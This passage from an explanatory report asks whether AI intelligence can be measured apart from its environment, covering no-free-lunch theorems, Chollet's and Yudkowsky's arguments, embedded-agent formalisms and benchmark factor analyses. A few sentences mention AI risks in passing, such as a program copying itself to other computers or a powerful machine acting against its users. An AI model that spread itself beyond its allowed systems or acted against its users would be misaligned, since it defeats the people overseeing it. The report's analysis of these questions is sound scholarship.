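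A much smaller set of problems can produce the same tie. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, explains that if all problems in a set are equally likely, all search algorithms tie exactly when the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling a problem's values among the options always gives a problem in the set. Suppose that one of four boxes contains a prize. The four possible problems form a closed set, since shuffling only moves the prize to another box, and every order of opening the boxes takes 2.5 tries on average to find the prize. Now add a fifth problem, in which the first two boxes both contain prizes. The set is no longer closed, because shuffling the fifth problem produces five more that aren't in it. Opening the first two boxes first now takes 2.2 tries on average to find a prize, while leaving them until last takes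 2.6.

Closed sets are rare. With four options and two possible values there are 16 problems, which can form 65,535 non-empty sets. Only 31 of these sets are closed, and the proportion falls quickly as the numbers of options and values grow. Sets of realistic problems also tend not to be closed. If an extra minute in the oven never turns the best cake into the worst, neighbouring options have similar values, and shuffling the values would destroy that pattern. Igel and Toussaint extended the result to problems with unequal probabilities, showing that all algorithms tie only if problems that are shuffles of each other are equally likely.

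When the condition fails, some algorithm is better than another by some measure, but the theorem doesn't show which one or by how much. Wolpert and Macready had already warned that a problem's structure helps only people who know it and build it into their algorithm. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) writes an algorithm's expected performance as a sum over all problems, multiplying its result on each problem by that problem's probability. This is a weighted average of the algorithm's row in the earlier table of performances. The row depends only on the algorithm and the weights depend only on the world, so the algorithm does well when it scores high on the more probable problems.

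### What equal weights assume

Equal weights amount to assuming that nobody can learn anything, though they may look like a modest way to treat an unknown world. Lattimore and Hutter's *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the example of a sky that has been blue for a thousand years. Under equal weights, it is still as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. Likewise, the first two labels give the mushroom learner no information about the third.

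Wolpert does not claim that all problems are equally likely in the real world. In 2020 he described the equal weights as a tool for proving results about unequal ones. He argues that nobody can formally justify preferring one algorithm to another without some assumption about which problems are likely. He adds that it is not enough to point out that real problems are not all equally likely, because as many sets of weights favour one algorithm as favour its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this argument counts all sets of weights equally, so it makes the same assumption about sets of weights that was originally made about problems. They also see little reason to think that learning problems arise with fixed probabilities at all.

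They do accept a weaker theorem that involves no averaging. For any rule that turns data alone into predictions, there is a problem on which it fails and some other rule succeeds. In the mushroom example, one can choose the labeling that contradicts the learner's guess, and a rule that always gives this labeling gets it right. So every such rule is biased towards certain problems. Leike and Hutter use much the same argument to prove that no agent loses to a rival in every computable environment.

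Most standard methods, however, need a model as well as data. A model is a set of hypotheses that the user is prepared to consider. Logistic regression, for instance, considers only rules that multiply each of an object's features by some number, add up the results, and convert the total into a probability. If one of the hypotheses in the model is true, a suitable Bayesian method (one that starts with a probability for each hypothesis and updates it on the data) will approach the accuracy of someone who knew the truth from the start. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that theorems of this kind justify standard methods relative to whatever model the user supplies, and that cross-validation is better than anti-cross-validation in this sense.

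The user still has to defend the model, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that each defence may rest on further assumptions without end. But the question is now about mushrooms rather than every possible world, so existing knowledge of mushrooms may help answer it. The guarantee is also explicitly relative to the environment, because it specifies the environments in which it holds.

### Are real problems simple?

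Lattimore and Hutter replace equal weights with Solomonoff's, which give more weight to labelings that a short program can produce. They prove that an algorithm can then beat chance. Their algorithm predicts 1 for every unseen object if all the training labels are 1, and otherwise performs no worse than random guessing. The labeling that gives 1 to everything has a very short program, so it keeps a fixed share of the weight however many objects there are. The labelings that give 1 throughout the training data and then change have a shrinking share as the number of objects grows. Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak" because it shows only that some advantage exists, and only when the training data include all but a few of the objects.

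They also study a more ambitious method, which picks the simplest labeling that fits the data. Take the sixteen binary strings from 0000 to 1111, each labeled with its own first digit. If the method is given only the first eight, all labeled 0, it will probably label everything 0 and get the other eight wrong. If it is given a random selection, it will very likely find the rule. So the learner needs varied examples as well as a world of simple problems. As with AIXI, no computer can carry out the method exactly.

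Giving simpler problems more weight helps even less with search. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) proves that some search algorithms beat others under this weighting, but that no computable algorithm does much better than random search. One likely reason is that a problem can be simple to describe and still be very hard to search. "The prize is in box 4,817 and the other boxes are empty" is a short description, but someone who hasn't heard it can only open boxes until the prize turns up.

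Wolpert responds that work of this kind merely assumes different weights, which is true, but experiments can test whether those weights suit the real world. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues did this in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2024) by using neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets. The better a network predicts the labels, the fewer bits it takes to record them, but the total has to include the bits for the network itself and for the decompression program. If the labels were random, the total would almost never be much smaller than a plain list of them. It was much smaller for most of the tabular datasets they tried and for two standard collections of small photographs.

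Random labels therefore describe these datasets very poorly, which is unsurprising because people collect data on things they expect to be able to predict. Goldblum and colleagues ran a more informative experiment with networks designed for images, which assume that neighbouring pixels belong together. They fed the networks tables on topics such as airline delays and clicks, turning each column into a pixel, so that neighbouring pixels had no special connection. The networks still predicted well. A mathematical limit on their error, calculated from their fit to the training data and how much the trained networks could be compressed, came close to their actual error. A general preference for simple rules seems to explain most of their success, with little due to their design for vision.

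Language models show a similar preference. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i, and measured the probability that OpenAI's GPT-3 models gave to each one. A sequence's probability fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula, roughly as in Solomonoff's theory, and the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, favoured simple sequences more strongly than the small ones did. Even untrained GPT-2 models, with random parameters, produced simpler sequences than chance would, in a comparison of 100,000 sequences of 100 symbols from each source. But simplicity in this test mostly meant repetition, which is a small part of what a short program can produce.

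Goldblum and colleagues also question the common inference that an expert must choose a suitable method for each new problem. Suppose a computer picks the best of 100 million candidate models by testing them on 20,000 held-back examples. With a probability of more than 99 per cent, the winner's error on new examples will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on the test. This holds whenever the test examples and new examples come from the same source, even in a random world where all 100 million models would be wrong about half the time. Automatic selection therefore finds a good model only if one of the candidates is already suited to the problem.

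Current designs also handle some simple problems badly, so a network can prefer simple rules and still be unable to learn some of them. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, do a limited amount of computation on each input. Goldblum and colleagues cite work in which transformers fail at simple recursive tasks, where a procedure has to call itself repeatedly.

### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's coins

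François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, argued in a 2017 essay against the idea that AI could improve itself explosively. One of his premises was that general intelligence does not exist. He said we know this "for a fact" from the no-free-lunch theorem, because no algorithm can beat chance across all possible problems. He concluded that if intelligence is an algorithm for solving problems, we can understand it only with respect to a specific problem.

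In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepts the theorem but denies that it matters, because in our world some sequences of events are more likely than others. His main example is Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting a coin of unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, the probability that the next flip is heads is (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). This is 1/2 before any flips and 5/6 after four heads and no tails.

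The table below compares it with two cruder predictors over 100 flips. One always gives heads a probability of 50 per cent and the other always gives 73 per cent. The score is the number of bits needed to record the flips using a predictor's probabilities. A result given probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so lower scores are better.

| Predictor | 73 heads in 100 | 7 heads in 100 | 50 heads in 100 |
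|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50 per cent | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Always 73 per cent | 84 | 179 | 117 |
| Laplace's rule | 87 | 41 | 103 |

The specialist wins with the coin it was made for, but only by 3 bits, and it does terribly with the other two. Laplace's rule adapts to any bias. If all sequences of 100 flips have equal weight, it needs about 102 bits on average, while the predictor that always gives 50 per cent needs exactly 100, the best possible. Those two extra bits are few compared with the 59 that the rule saves with a coin that rarely lands on heads. The exact tie between algorithms does not apply here because scoring in bits, like squared error, favours cautious predictions.

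Yudkowsky ranks predictors by how wide a range of structured worlds they can handle. The fixed guess of 73 per cent is the narrowest, followed by Laplace's rule. A person ranks higher because people can notice that heads, tails, tails keeps repeating, while Laplace's rule only settles on a one-third chance of heads. Solomonoff's method ranks highest. By this standard, a human is more general than an octopus. People can work on the Moon, even though evolution never prepared them to live there, because it is enough like the Earth for past experience to remain a guide.

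This is a good answer to Chollet's use of the theorem, but the ordering is still relative to a class of environments. MIRI's reply grants that a person would stop functioning in a universe where the past was no guide to the future. The examples also involve only prediction, though Yudkowsky notes that knowing the bias in advance could matter a great deal if survival depended on the first few flips.

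If all problems are weighted equally, the theorem also implies that people perform no better on average than octopuses or coin flips. Anyone who thinks people are better than octopuses at medicine or engineering is giving some problems more weight than others, and with those weights the theorem sets no limit on how far an AI system might surpass people. Chollet's conclusion that intelligence makes sense only relative to some set of problems may be right, but that set can be very large, and the theorem does not rule out an AI system that is better than us at nearly all of the problems we care about.

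### General or universal?

The argument returned in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he called human generality an illusion and said, as an example, that people are bad at chess because they lack the speed and memory to explore the tree of possible moves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis conceded that any finite system must specialise somewhat in the problems it learns from. By "general" he meant that a system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He compared this to a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which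 can compute anything computable, and he regards brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, answers that people are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. Even if brains are roughly Turing machines, they have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a "tiny sliver" of possible problems. On this view, we feel general because we can't perceive what we are unable to do.

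Hassabis's definition is generous. Every ordinary computer, even one with no software installed, can run any program given unlimited time and memory. Learning is a stronger requirement, but the phrase "given enough time and memory" removes the limits that separate fast learners from very poor ones. The word "approximate" also allows for a real gap, because, as Goldblum and colleagues note, a transformer with a finite context (the amount of text it can take into account at once) isn't a full Turing machine even when it writes out its reasoning step by step.

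But the sliver argument doesn't distinguish between systems either. If each way of answering yes or no to every possible 60-bit input counts as a problem, there are more than 2^(10¹⁸) problems, because there are about 10¹⁸ inputs. A machine with 10¹⁵ bits of memory, or about 125 terabytes, can be in at most 2^(10¹⁵) states, so the share of these problems it could ever represent is practically zero. The same is true of a pocket calculator, a person and any AI system that anyone will build. Almost all the problems they miss are tables of random answers, which have no description much shorter than the table itself. Calling the remainder a sliver counts every problem equally, and that same assumption makes the no-free-lunch theorem irrelevant to real tasks.

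### What limited resources add

Goldfeder and colleagues have a better argument, though they present it as a restatement of the no-free-lunch theorem. A system with finite energy that concentrates on a finite set of tasks will do better at them than one that spreads its energy over infinitely many, because the energy for each task then approaches zero. This argument is unrelated to the theorem. Wolpert and Macready ignore computing time, and their result that all algorithms perform equally well on average over all problems would hold even with unlimited energy. The energy argument doesn't depend on an average over all problems, so it can apply in a world as orderly as ours.

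The argument assumes that each task needs its own share of energy. Laplace's rule is a counterexample, because one short formula can estimate any of infinitely many possible biases. How much a generalist sacrifices depends on how much its tasks have in common. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks at once can improve performance when the tasks share structure, but point out that it can reduce it when tasks compete for the same parameters. They add that planning across arbitrary environments is intractable in the worst case, while a specialist can restrict itself to environments where planning is easier.

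The empirical evidence that Goldfeder and colleagues offer is suggestive at best. Biologists find that a species adapted to many environments is seldom ideally adapted to any one of them. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, made dramatic progress with a design and training specific to that task. This shows that specialisation can work very well, but Goldfeder and colleagues do not compare AlphaFold with a general system that had the same data and computing power. Goldblum and colleagues describe the opposite trend, with transformers replacing specialised designs for images, language and tables. However, that trend is mostly towards a shared architecture, which can still be used to train many separate specialists.

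Goldfeder and colleagues also dismiss Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as infeasible, arguing that no finite system could perform well in all computable environments. But the definition doesn't require that, since it gives weak agents a score too.

Instead of general intelligence, they propose aiming for a system that can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. They don't specify what makes a task useful, so someone still has to decide how to weight the tasks. Hassabis could accept most of this, since he grants that finite systems specialise, and such a system would hardly reassure someone who worries about powerful AI. The remaining dispute is mainly about how much a single system loses by taking on many tasks.

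Goldfeder and colleagues expect an AI that folds both proteins and laundry to fall short of a specialist in proteins, but they concede an important exception for an AI with specialised parts, such as separate sub-models and a mechanism that sends each job to the right one. Many large models already send each input to a selected subset of their parameters. From the outside, a collection of specialists with good routing is one agent that scores high in many columns of the table. Limited resources may therefore determine how a broadly capable system has to be built and how much it costs to run, without preventing anyone from building it.

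## Bodies, tools and the boundary between agent and environment

So far this report has treated the agent as a rule that chooses actions and everything else as its environment. That line is easy to draw in chess, but harder when the agent has a body, keeps notes or runs on a computer that is part of its environment. Some writers conclude that no ability belongs to an agent alone.

### The ant and the walker

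In *The Psychology of Thinking*, Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, describes an ant walking home across a beach. The ant climbs steep slopes at an angle and goes round pebbles, so its path is irregular and hard to describe. Someone who saw only a drawing of the path might take it for the track of a skier, or of a boat sailing upwind among shoals. A machine with a few simple rules, such as "if you can't cross it, go round it", might leave much the same track. Simon's hypothesis is that the ant is simple and that the complexity of its path mostly reflects the beach.

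He then proposes the same about human thinking, but because people remember a great deal, he prefers to count a person's memory as part of the environment to which the thinker adapts. This puts the boundary between agent and environment inside the head. On the same principle, most of what a language model learned in training would be environment, leaving little to call the agent.

The hypothesis is about how complicated behaviour looks, not how well it works. Simon adds that the ant sees only a short way ahead, so it is easily trapped into long detours. Its success therefore varies from beach to beach, but how well it would do on each beach can still be a fact about the ant.

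*Passive Dynamic Walking* (McGeer, 1990) describes a machine that depends even more on its surroundings. It is a pair of stiff legs jointed at the hip, with no motor or controller. McGeer started it by hand at the top of a ramp, and after a few steps it settled into a steady walk. On a slope of 2.5 per cent it walked at 0.46 metres per second. Each footfall loses some energy, and the descent replaces it. A wagon wheel without its rim similarly rolls steadily downhill on the ends of its spokes but stops on level ground. Allowing for friction, McGeer calculated that the machine's walk would be unstable on slopes of less than 0.8 per cent.

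So whether the machine can walk depends on a difference in slope that a pedestrian would hardly notice. The legs matter too, since a brick on the same ramp doesn't walk. We can find out what the legs and the slope each contribute by changing one while keeping the other fixed. *Actuating a Simple 3D Passive Dynamic Walker* describes a walker of this kind with added motors that can walk on flat ground and up a small slope. Its mechanical design made its controllers relatively easy to write. If the agent is only the rule that chooses actions, the legs are part of its environment, and a mediocre controller with good legs may well outperform a better one with bad legs.

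### What surroundings offer

Gibson's idea of affordances describes the same dependence from the side of the environment. *The Theory of Affordances* lists terrain, shelter, water, fire, tools and other animals among the things that afford something to an animal. *To see things is to perceive what they afford* explains that affordances can be bad for the animal as well as good. They depend on the animal's body, so a stair that an adult can climb may be too high for a baby. They exist whether or not the animal notices them, so a cliff affords a fall even to someone who hasn't seen it. Gibson also hypothesized, more radically, that animals perceive affordances directly in the layout of surfaces, without first building a neutral picture of the scene. AI safety testers have borrowed the word for things like internet access.

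The roboticist Rodney Brooks also rejected the neutral picture. He opposed designs in which a robot's sensors feed a central model of the world, a planner consults the model, and the motors carry out the plan. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) reports on mobile robots that worked without supervision in ordinary offices. Brooks built them from many parts that run in parallel, each connecting perception directly to action. Such a robot has no central reasoner whose intelligence could be measured, but we can still measure how well the robot gets around an office. Oren Etzioni's reply, *Intelligence without Robots*, argues that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, and that operating systems and databases are also real environments and cost less to work with. Many of today's AI agents work in environments like these, and Brooks's approach carries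 over to them, since an agent that can list the files in a folder doesn't need to remember them.

### Is Otto intelligent without Manhattan?

*Extended Intelligence* (Barack and Jaegle, 2022) goes further and argues that agents on their own are not intelligent at all. Its first premise is that intelligence is a disposition to perform tasks. Intelligence comes in degrees, so a cook who makes barely edible pancakes still has a little of it.

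Barack and Jaegle also hold that performance generally changes when the context does, and illustrate this with three men who have Alzheimer's disease. Otto takes wrong turns on his way from his hotel to a museum in Manhattan, but eventually gets there thanks to the regular street grid. Notto makes the same kind of journey with a notebook of directions and does much better. Wotto has lost his phone on a hike in the woods and can't find his way back to his car. They conclude that the disposition to find one's way belongs to the man and his context together.

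Barack and Jaegle compare an agent and its surroundings to a battery, a copper wire and a bulb socket, which together are disposed to light any bulb that someone screws in. No single part or pair of parts will light a bulb, so the disposition belongs to the whole. The argument relies on the principle that nothing can have a disposition if its own make-up, as it stands, stops the disposition from ever showing. A battery alone is therefore not disposed to light bulbs. They conclude that no agent alone is disposed to perform tasks, because it can't perform them unless the right things are around it.

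They recognise that this argument seems to include too much in the intelligent system. A plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but the carbon dioxide in the air is not part of the plant. Similarly, Notto's need for the notebook may not make it part of what is intelligent. They respond by excluding anything that tasks of all types require. Notto needs oxygen to find his way, but he would also need it to play tennis or solve equations, so oxygen is excluded. The notebook matters for navigation in particular, so it counts. They don't claim that this rule settles every case.

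It gives odd results for software. A network connection that a model used only to look up facts would be part of the intelligent system. If the developer rebuilt the model to need the connection for everything, the connection would become background, like oxygen, even though the model depended on it more.

The main step of the argument is also open to question. "If he were in Manhattan, he would reach the museum" can be true of Otto wherever he is, even in the woods. Lewis's account of dispositions would allow us to put Manhattan into the condition and attribute the disposition to Otto. Likewise, the battery is disposed to light a bulb if someone supplies a wire and a socket. Barack and Jaegle test Otto by asking what he would do if he were placed in Manhattan, and he passes. Wotto fails because they ask about the woods instead. Their cases are equally consistent with one man who gets different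 results in different places and with several systems that each get one result. Barack and Jaegle present their thesis as a claim about what is really intelligent rather than about words, but they add in a note that they would be content to call the agent-in-context simply "the agent", which suggests that less depends on the thesis than its wording implies.

### Comparing agents in the same context

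Barack and Jaegle also claim that intelligences are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale exists for comparing them across agents and contexts. Their example is Fred, a master toolmaker of the Stone Age, and George, who pushes buttons in an automated city in the year 3000. Fred has spent years learning to make the best axes of his time. George makes far better tools with far less effort because the machinery does the work. George would do better than Fred on a modern intelligence test but worse on a test of the skills that Fred's world required.

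We can still compare the two men by giving both a piece of flint and then putting both in front of the control panel. Fred would surely do better with the flint, and George would probably do better at the panel. Weight similarly depends on the planet, and we can compare two rocks by weighing them on the same one. But the heavier rock is heavier on every planet, while the more capable of two agents can change with the context.

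Barack and Jaegle accept most of this. They say that experiments with a fixed context avoid incommensurability because they measure one particular task, doing well in that evaluation. They also accept that one can average over contexts, but point out that this requires choosing weights. That is correct, but it doesn't rule out comparing two agents' performances context by context.

The same concession weakens their claim that artificial general intelligence, in the strict sense, is impossible. They consider the objection that someone might build a machine that outperforms the smartest person at everything people now do. They reply that the machine would by then be part of the human context, just as the factory is part of George's. People who can hand any job to the machine can get done whatever it can do. But we can also compare the machine with people who cannot use it, and anyone who worries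 that such a machine might act against its users needs that comparison.

Deciding whether two agents are in the same context takes some care. Agre and Horswill point out in *Lifeworld Analysis* that agents with different senses and possible actions face different tasks, even if their goals and physical surroundings are identical. A cat and a cook in the same kitchen, for example, can do different things with the cupboards. Similarly, a model that reads only text and one that also reads images face different tasks on the same web page. A tester can fairly compare the two models in either of two ways, which answer different questions. The tester can give both models the page as it is, which counts the ability to read images as part of the agent, or give both a plain transcript, which leaves that ability out of the comparison.

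### Moving the boundary

Redrawing the line between agent and environment need not change what happens. A program that learns to play a video game from the screen often shrinks the image first, and this step can count as part of either the agent or the environment. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, shows that this choice makes no difference to what many learning programs do but can change what theorems imply about them.

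In Jiang's simplest example, two situations are equally common, and the only available action earns 1 in one of them and 0 in the other. The learner predicts 0.5 for both because a step in the process makes them look alike. This step can be counted as part of the environment or part of the agent without changing the program or its results. If it belongs to the environment, there is only one situation, the prediction is correct, and a standard theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5. If it belongs to the agent, there are two situations, the learner is wrong about each, and the same theorem guarantees only an average of at least −0.5, which is uninformative because rewards are never negative.

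Taking away part of the environment is different, because the results can change. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) treats an agent as a small machine inside the environment that runs it, and proves that the agent's number of internal states limits its capacity. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) reports experiments, with several learning algorithms and environments, in which the surroundings served as extra memory. Suppose a robot has to clean twenty rooms in any order. It needs 20 bits of memory to record which ones are done, but it needs no such record if it shuts the door of each finished room. Its internal memory is still limited, but that no longer restricts how many rooms it can clean. If someone wedges the doors open, the robot needs the internal record again, so its memory can again restrict the number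 of rooms.

### An agent made of bits

Legg and Hutter's measure places the agent outside the environment, where nothing can damage it and it can compute for as long as it likes. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, put it inside. Their agent is a string of bits that the environment stores, runs and can alter. The designers choose only the initial string, which may have at most a fixed number of bits. After that, the laws of the environment determine which string comes next. The value of a history h of strings is:

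V(h) = Σ ρ(π | h) × [γ × u(h, π) + V(h, π)], summed over all possible next strings π

Here ρ(π | h) is the probability that the environment produces the string π next, and u is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good the history is up to and including π. The factor γ is the weight of the current time step, and the weights of all steps add up to 1. The most intelligent agent is the initial string with the highest value.

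Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Part of the initial pattern is the agent's "heart", and u is 1 while the heart is intact and 0 otherwise. Moving patterns called gliders can hit and destroy the heart. The best agent is the initial pattern whose heart lasts longest on average.

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose that only three steps count, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Pattern A stands still, and a glider always destroys its heart on the second step, so A scores 0.5. Pattern B moves about, and its heart survives each step with a probability of 0.8, so B scores 0.8/2 + 0.64/4 + 0.512/4 = 0.688. In a world without gliders, A scores 1. If B's own movements are what sometimes destroy its heart, B still scores 0.688 there and ranks below A.

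The score thus belongs to an initial string in a particular world, or in ρ, our best estimate of that world. This definition is more realistic than Legg and Hutter's, but no easier to apply. Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ", and Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that the framework provides no way to calculate ρ from an agent's observations.

It also leaves open which part of the world is the agent once the process has started. The pattern can drift away from its original cells or grow beyond its initial length, and Orseau and Ring accept that the boundary may quickly blur or disappear. They suggest reading the later strings simply as showing whatever part of the environment the utility function takes as input. A program that copied itself to other computers would raise the same question in practice.

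An agent inside its environment may also have to reason about itself. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) summarises work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on agents that treat their own future versions as ordinary parts of the world. In one model based on formal logic, naive approaches can let such an agent put off an important task forever. Orseau and Ring avoid this problem because their formula scores a string by what happens to it, regardless of how the string reasons, but someone trying to build the best string could not set the problem aside so easily.

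### Software and the machine that runs it

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, writes a program's success as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ is whatever interprets it and f₃ is the surrounding reality. Suppose a program outputs a 1, which makes one robot turn left, towards a charging station, and another turn right, away from it. Both robots run the same program, but only the first recharges. So a claim about success is incomplete if it mentions only f₁. Bennett generalises here from Leike and Hutter's results about reference machines. He calls the idea of a software mind "computational dualism", after Descartes, who thought an immaterial mind moved the body through the pineal gland.

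The observation is correct, but we can accommodate it easily by treating the running system, f₂(f₁), as the agent and f₃ as its environment. Copies of a model behave much the same on many similar machines, so in everyday use a model's name can stand for the model as it normally runs. A file can't do anything unless something runs it, but people run AI models when they test them.

Bennett instead describes mind, body and world together, without separating software from hardware. A learner should then choose the rule that fits its examples while excluding the fewest other possibilities, which Bennett calls the weakest rule. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) reports that, in experiments with binary arithmetic, choosing the weakest rule generalised 110 to 500 per cent better than preferring simple rules. The proof that this choice is best assumes that all tasks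 are equally likely, on the ground that the environment has no preferences among goals. But equal weighting is a choice, as it was in the no-free-lunch theorems, so the measure is not as objective as Bennett intends.

The 2025 paper compares systems without weighting tasks. It ranks A above B if A can complete every task that B can and at least one that B can't. This leaves many pairs of systems unranked, as methods without weights usually do.

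Bennett concludes that artificial general intelligence will be "safer, but more limited" than theorists have supposed, because physical systems are finite and fall short of the ideal. But people are also finite, and the result does not quantify how far a machine could surpass them or show that a more limited system is safe.

### Agents, goals and frames

All these proposals start with an agent, or at least with an initial string and a goal for judging it. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object that this leaves out the process by which agents and goals come to exist. They say that under Legg and Hutter's definition, someone has already drawn the boundary between agent and environment, fixed the environment and set the problem. A baby learning to talk does not start with such a clear problem. They propose to call the formative process itself intelligent. They think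 a universal goal would not help, because whatever served one part of the process would harm another.

They are right that we can't learn where a standard of success came from by measuring success. They overstate the case when they say the definition excludes environments with other intelligent agents, because Legg and Hutter's class contains every computable environment, including those populated by other programs. They also admit that nobody can ever state their own concept clearly. Testers can take a more modest lesson from them and redraw the boundary between agent and environment when a system acquires new tools or goals.

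*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that we can't even say whether something is an agent until we choose a frame. It starts from a common definition on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, pursues a goal and adapts what it does to what it senses. Applying each condition requires a choice. We could draw the boundary around a person holding a stick to include the stick or leave it out. Whether something originates its own actions depends on which causes we include in our model. We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has that as its goal, or that a rock aims for the bottom of the hill, so we have to decide what counts as having a goal. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if adapting means changing the rule.

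Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof for later. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, but their examples show only that several frames are plausible, so we have to say which one we are using. Speed also depends on a frame. A passenger can be still relative to the train and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground, but whether the train hits a car on the crossing is the same in every frame. Similarly, whether a program has emptied a bank account doesn't depend on whether we call the program an agent.

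### Where a car may drive

Makers of driverless cars limit their claims about what a car can do to particular environments. They specify an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the car should be able to drive without human help, such as certain roads, speeds and kinds of weather. They make no claim about how it would drive in other conditions.

Waymo has reported that its self-driving cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the places where the cars operate. Such a comparison is strong evidence about the cars' safety in those conditions. But it is an average weighted by where the cars drove, so a rare situation that they handle badly would hardly affect it.

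Suppose a company's self-driving cars drive well on city streets but sometimes enter closed construction zones on freeways. A regulator can bar the cars from freeways and still allow them on city streets. Neither the regulator nor the company has to decide first how well the software drives in general.

Such a list of conditions has a weakness, because road crews can turn an ordinary freeway into a very different environment overnight. The car then has to recognise that conditions have changed, and how well it does that also depends on its surroundings. When it fails, a company that runs its own fleet can at least keep the cars off the freeways, but a developer that has published a model for anyone to download cannot control where people use it.

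## One general ability or many: correlations between benchmark scores

A driverless car's list of approved conditions doesn't describe how able its software is in general. It seems natural to describe language models by their general ability, because a model that beats another at coding will usually beat it at law and biology too. The psychologist Charles Spearman observed a similar pattern in people in 1904. Those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general intelligence, g, was responsible.

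A general factor is a single statistical variable that accounts for much of the correlation between scores on different tests. If a general ability lies behind the scores of AI models, it would be a good candidate for a capability that a model takes with it from one environment to another. But a general factor is a summary of a table of scores, and we would need further argument to show that it corresponds to anything inside the models.

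### From a table to a factor

The table has a row for each model and a column for each test. The researcher first rescales the columns so that they all have the same average and spread, then calculates the correlation between each pair of tests. This is 1 if the scores rise exactly in step, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and negative if high scores on one test go with low scores on the other. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This is the first component, and its share of the variance is the part of the table's total spread that it accounts for. If there are K tests and every pair correlates at r, where r is not negative, the share is:

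(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

If five tests all correlate with one another at 0.8, the first principal component accounts for 84 per cent of the variance in their standardised scores. It would account for 20 per cent even if the tests were uncorrelated, so the share is hard to interpret without knowing the number of tests. Factor analysis, a related method, splits each score into a part common to the tests and a part specific to that test, and it usually gives a lower share.

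The result depends heavily on which models are in the table, as these invented scores show.

| Model | Year | Coding | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2022 | 20 | 30 |
| Q | 2022 | 25 | 25 |
| R | 2022 | 30 | 20 |
| S | 2025 | 70 | 80 |
| T | 2025 | 75 | 75 |
| U | 2025 | 80 | 70 |

Across all six models, coding and maths correlate at 0.95, and the first component accounts for 97 per cent of the variance. Within either year alone, the correlation is −1, so the models that are better at coding are worse at maths. The results for all six models are useful to someone studying progress since 2022, but they would mislead someone choosing between the 2025 models.

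### How strongly models' scores correlate

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analysed how 591 language models from a public repository scored on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. In the paper's factor analysis, a general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance, compared with the 40 to 50 per cent usually found in people. A principal component analysis of the same correlations would have given a higher figure, about 75 per cent or more.

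The length and similarity of the tests partly explain the contrast with people. The tests had a median of 300 questions, and models don't get tired, so chance affects their scores less. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. Some of the tests were also very alike. Scores on two history exams correlated at 0.97, and none of the 12 tests covered spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac accept that this similarity may have inflated the general factor.

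They had also expected four narrower factors, based on the standard classification of human abilities, but that model did not fit the data. They found only one narrower factor, which combined knowledge with reading. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts their single general factor with a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues, which found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

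Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to separate shared ability from shared progress. For 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below it. The first component's share fell to 77 per cent, so models that were good for their date on one benchmark were mostly good for their date on the others. Model size could still explain this, because developers often release a large model and a small one together, and the large one will probably be above the line on nearly every benchmark.

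The evidence for the "fall" in Krakauer's title is weaker. The share was 92 per cent for seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77 per cent for seven released in the following six months. Krakauer gives 64 per cent for later models, but this is based on four models and four tests. No group large enough to check had a second component bigger than one would expect from randomly shuffled scores.

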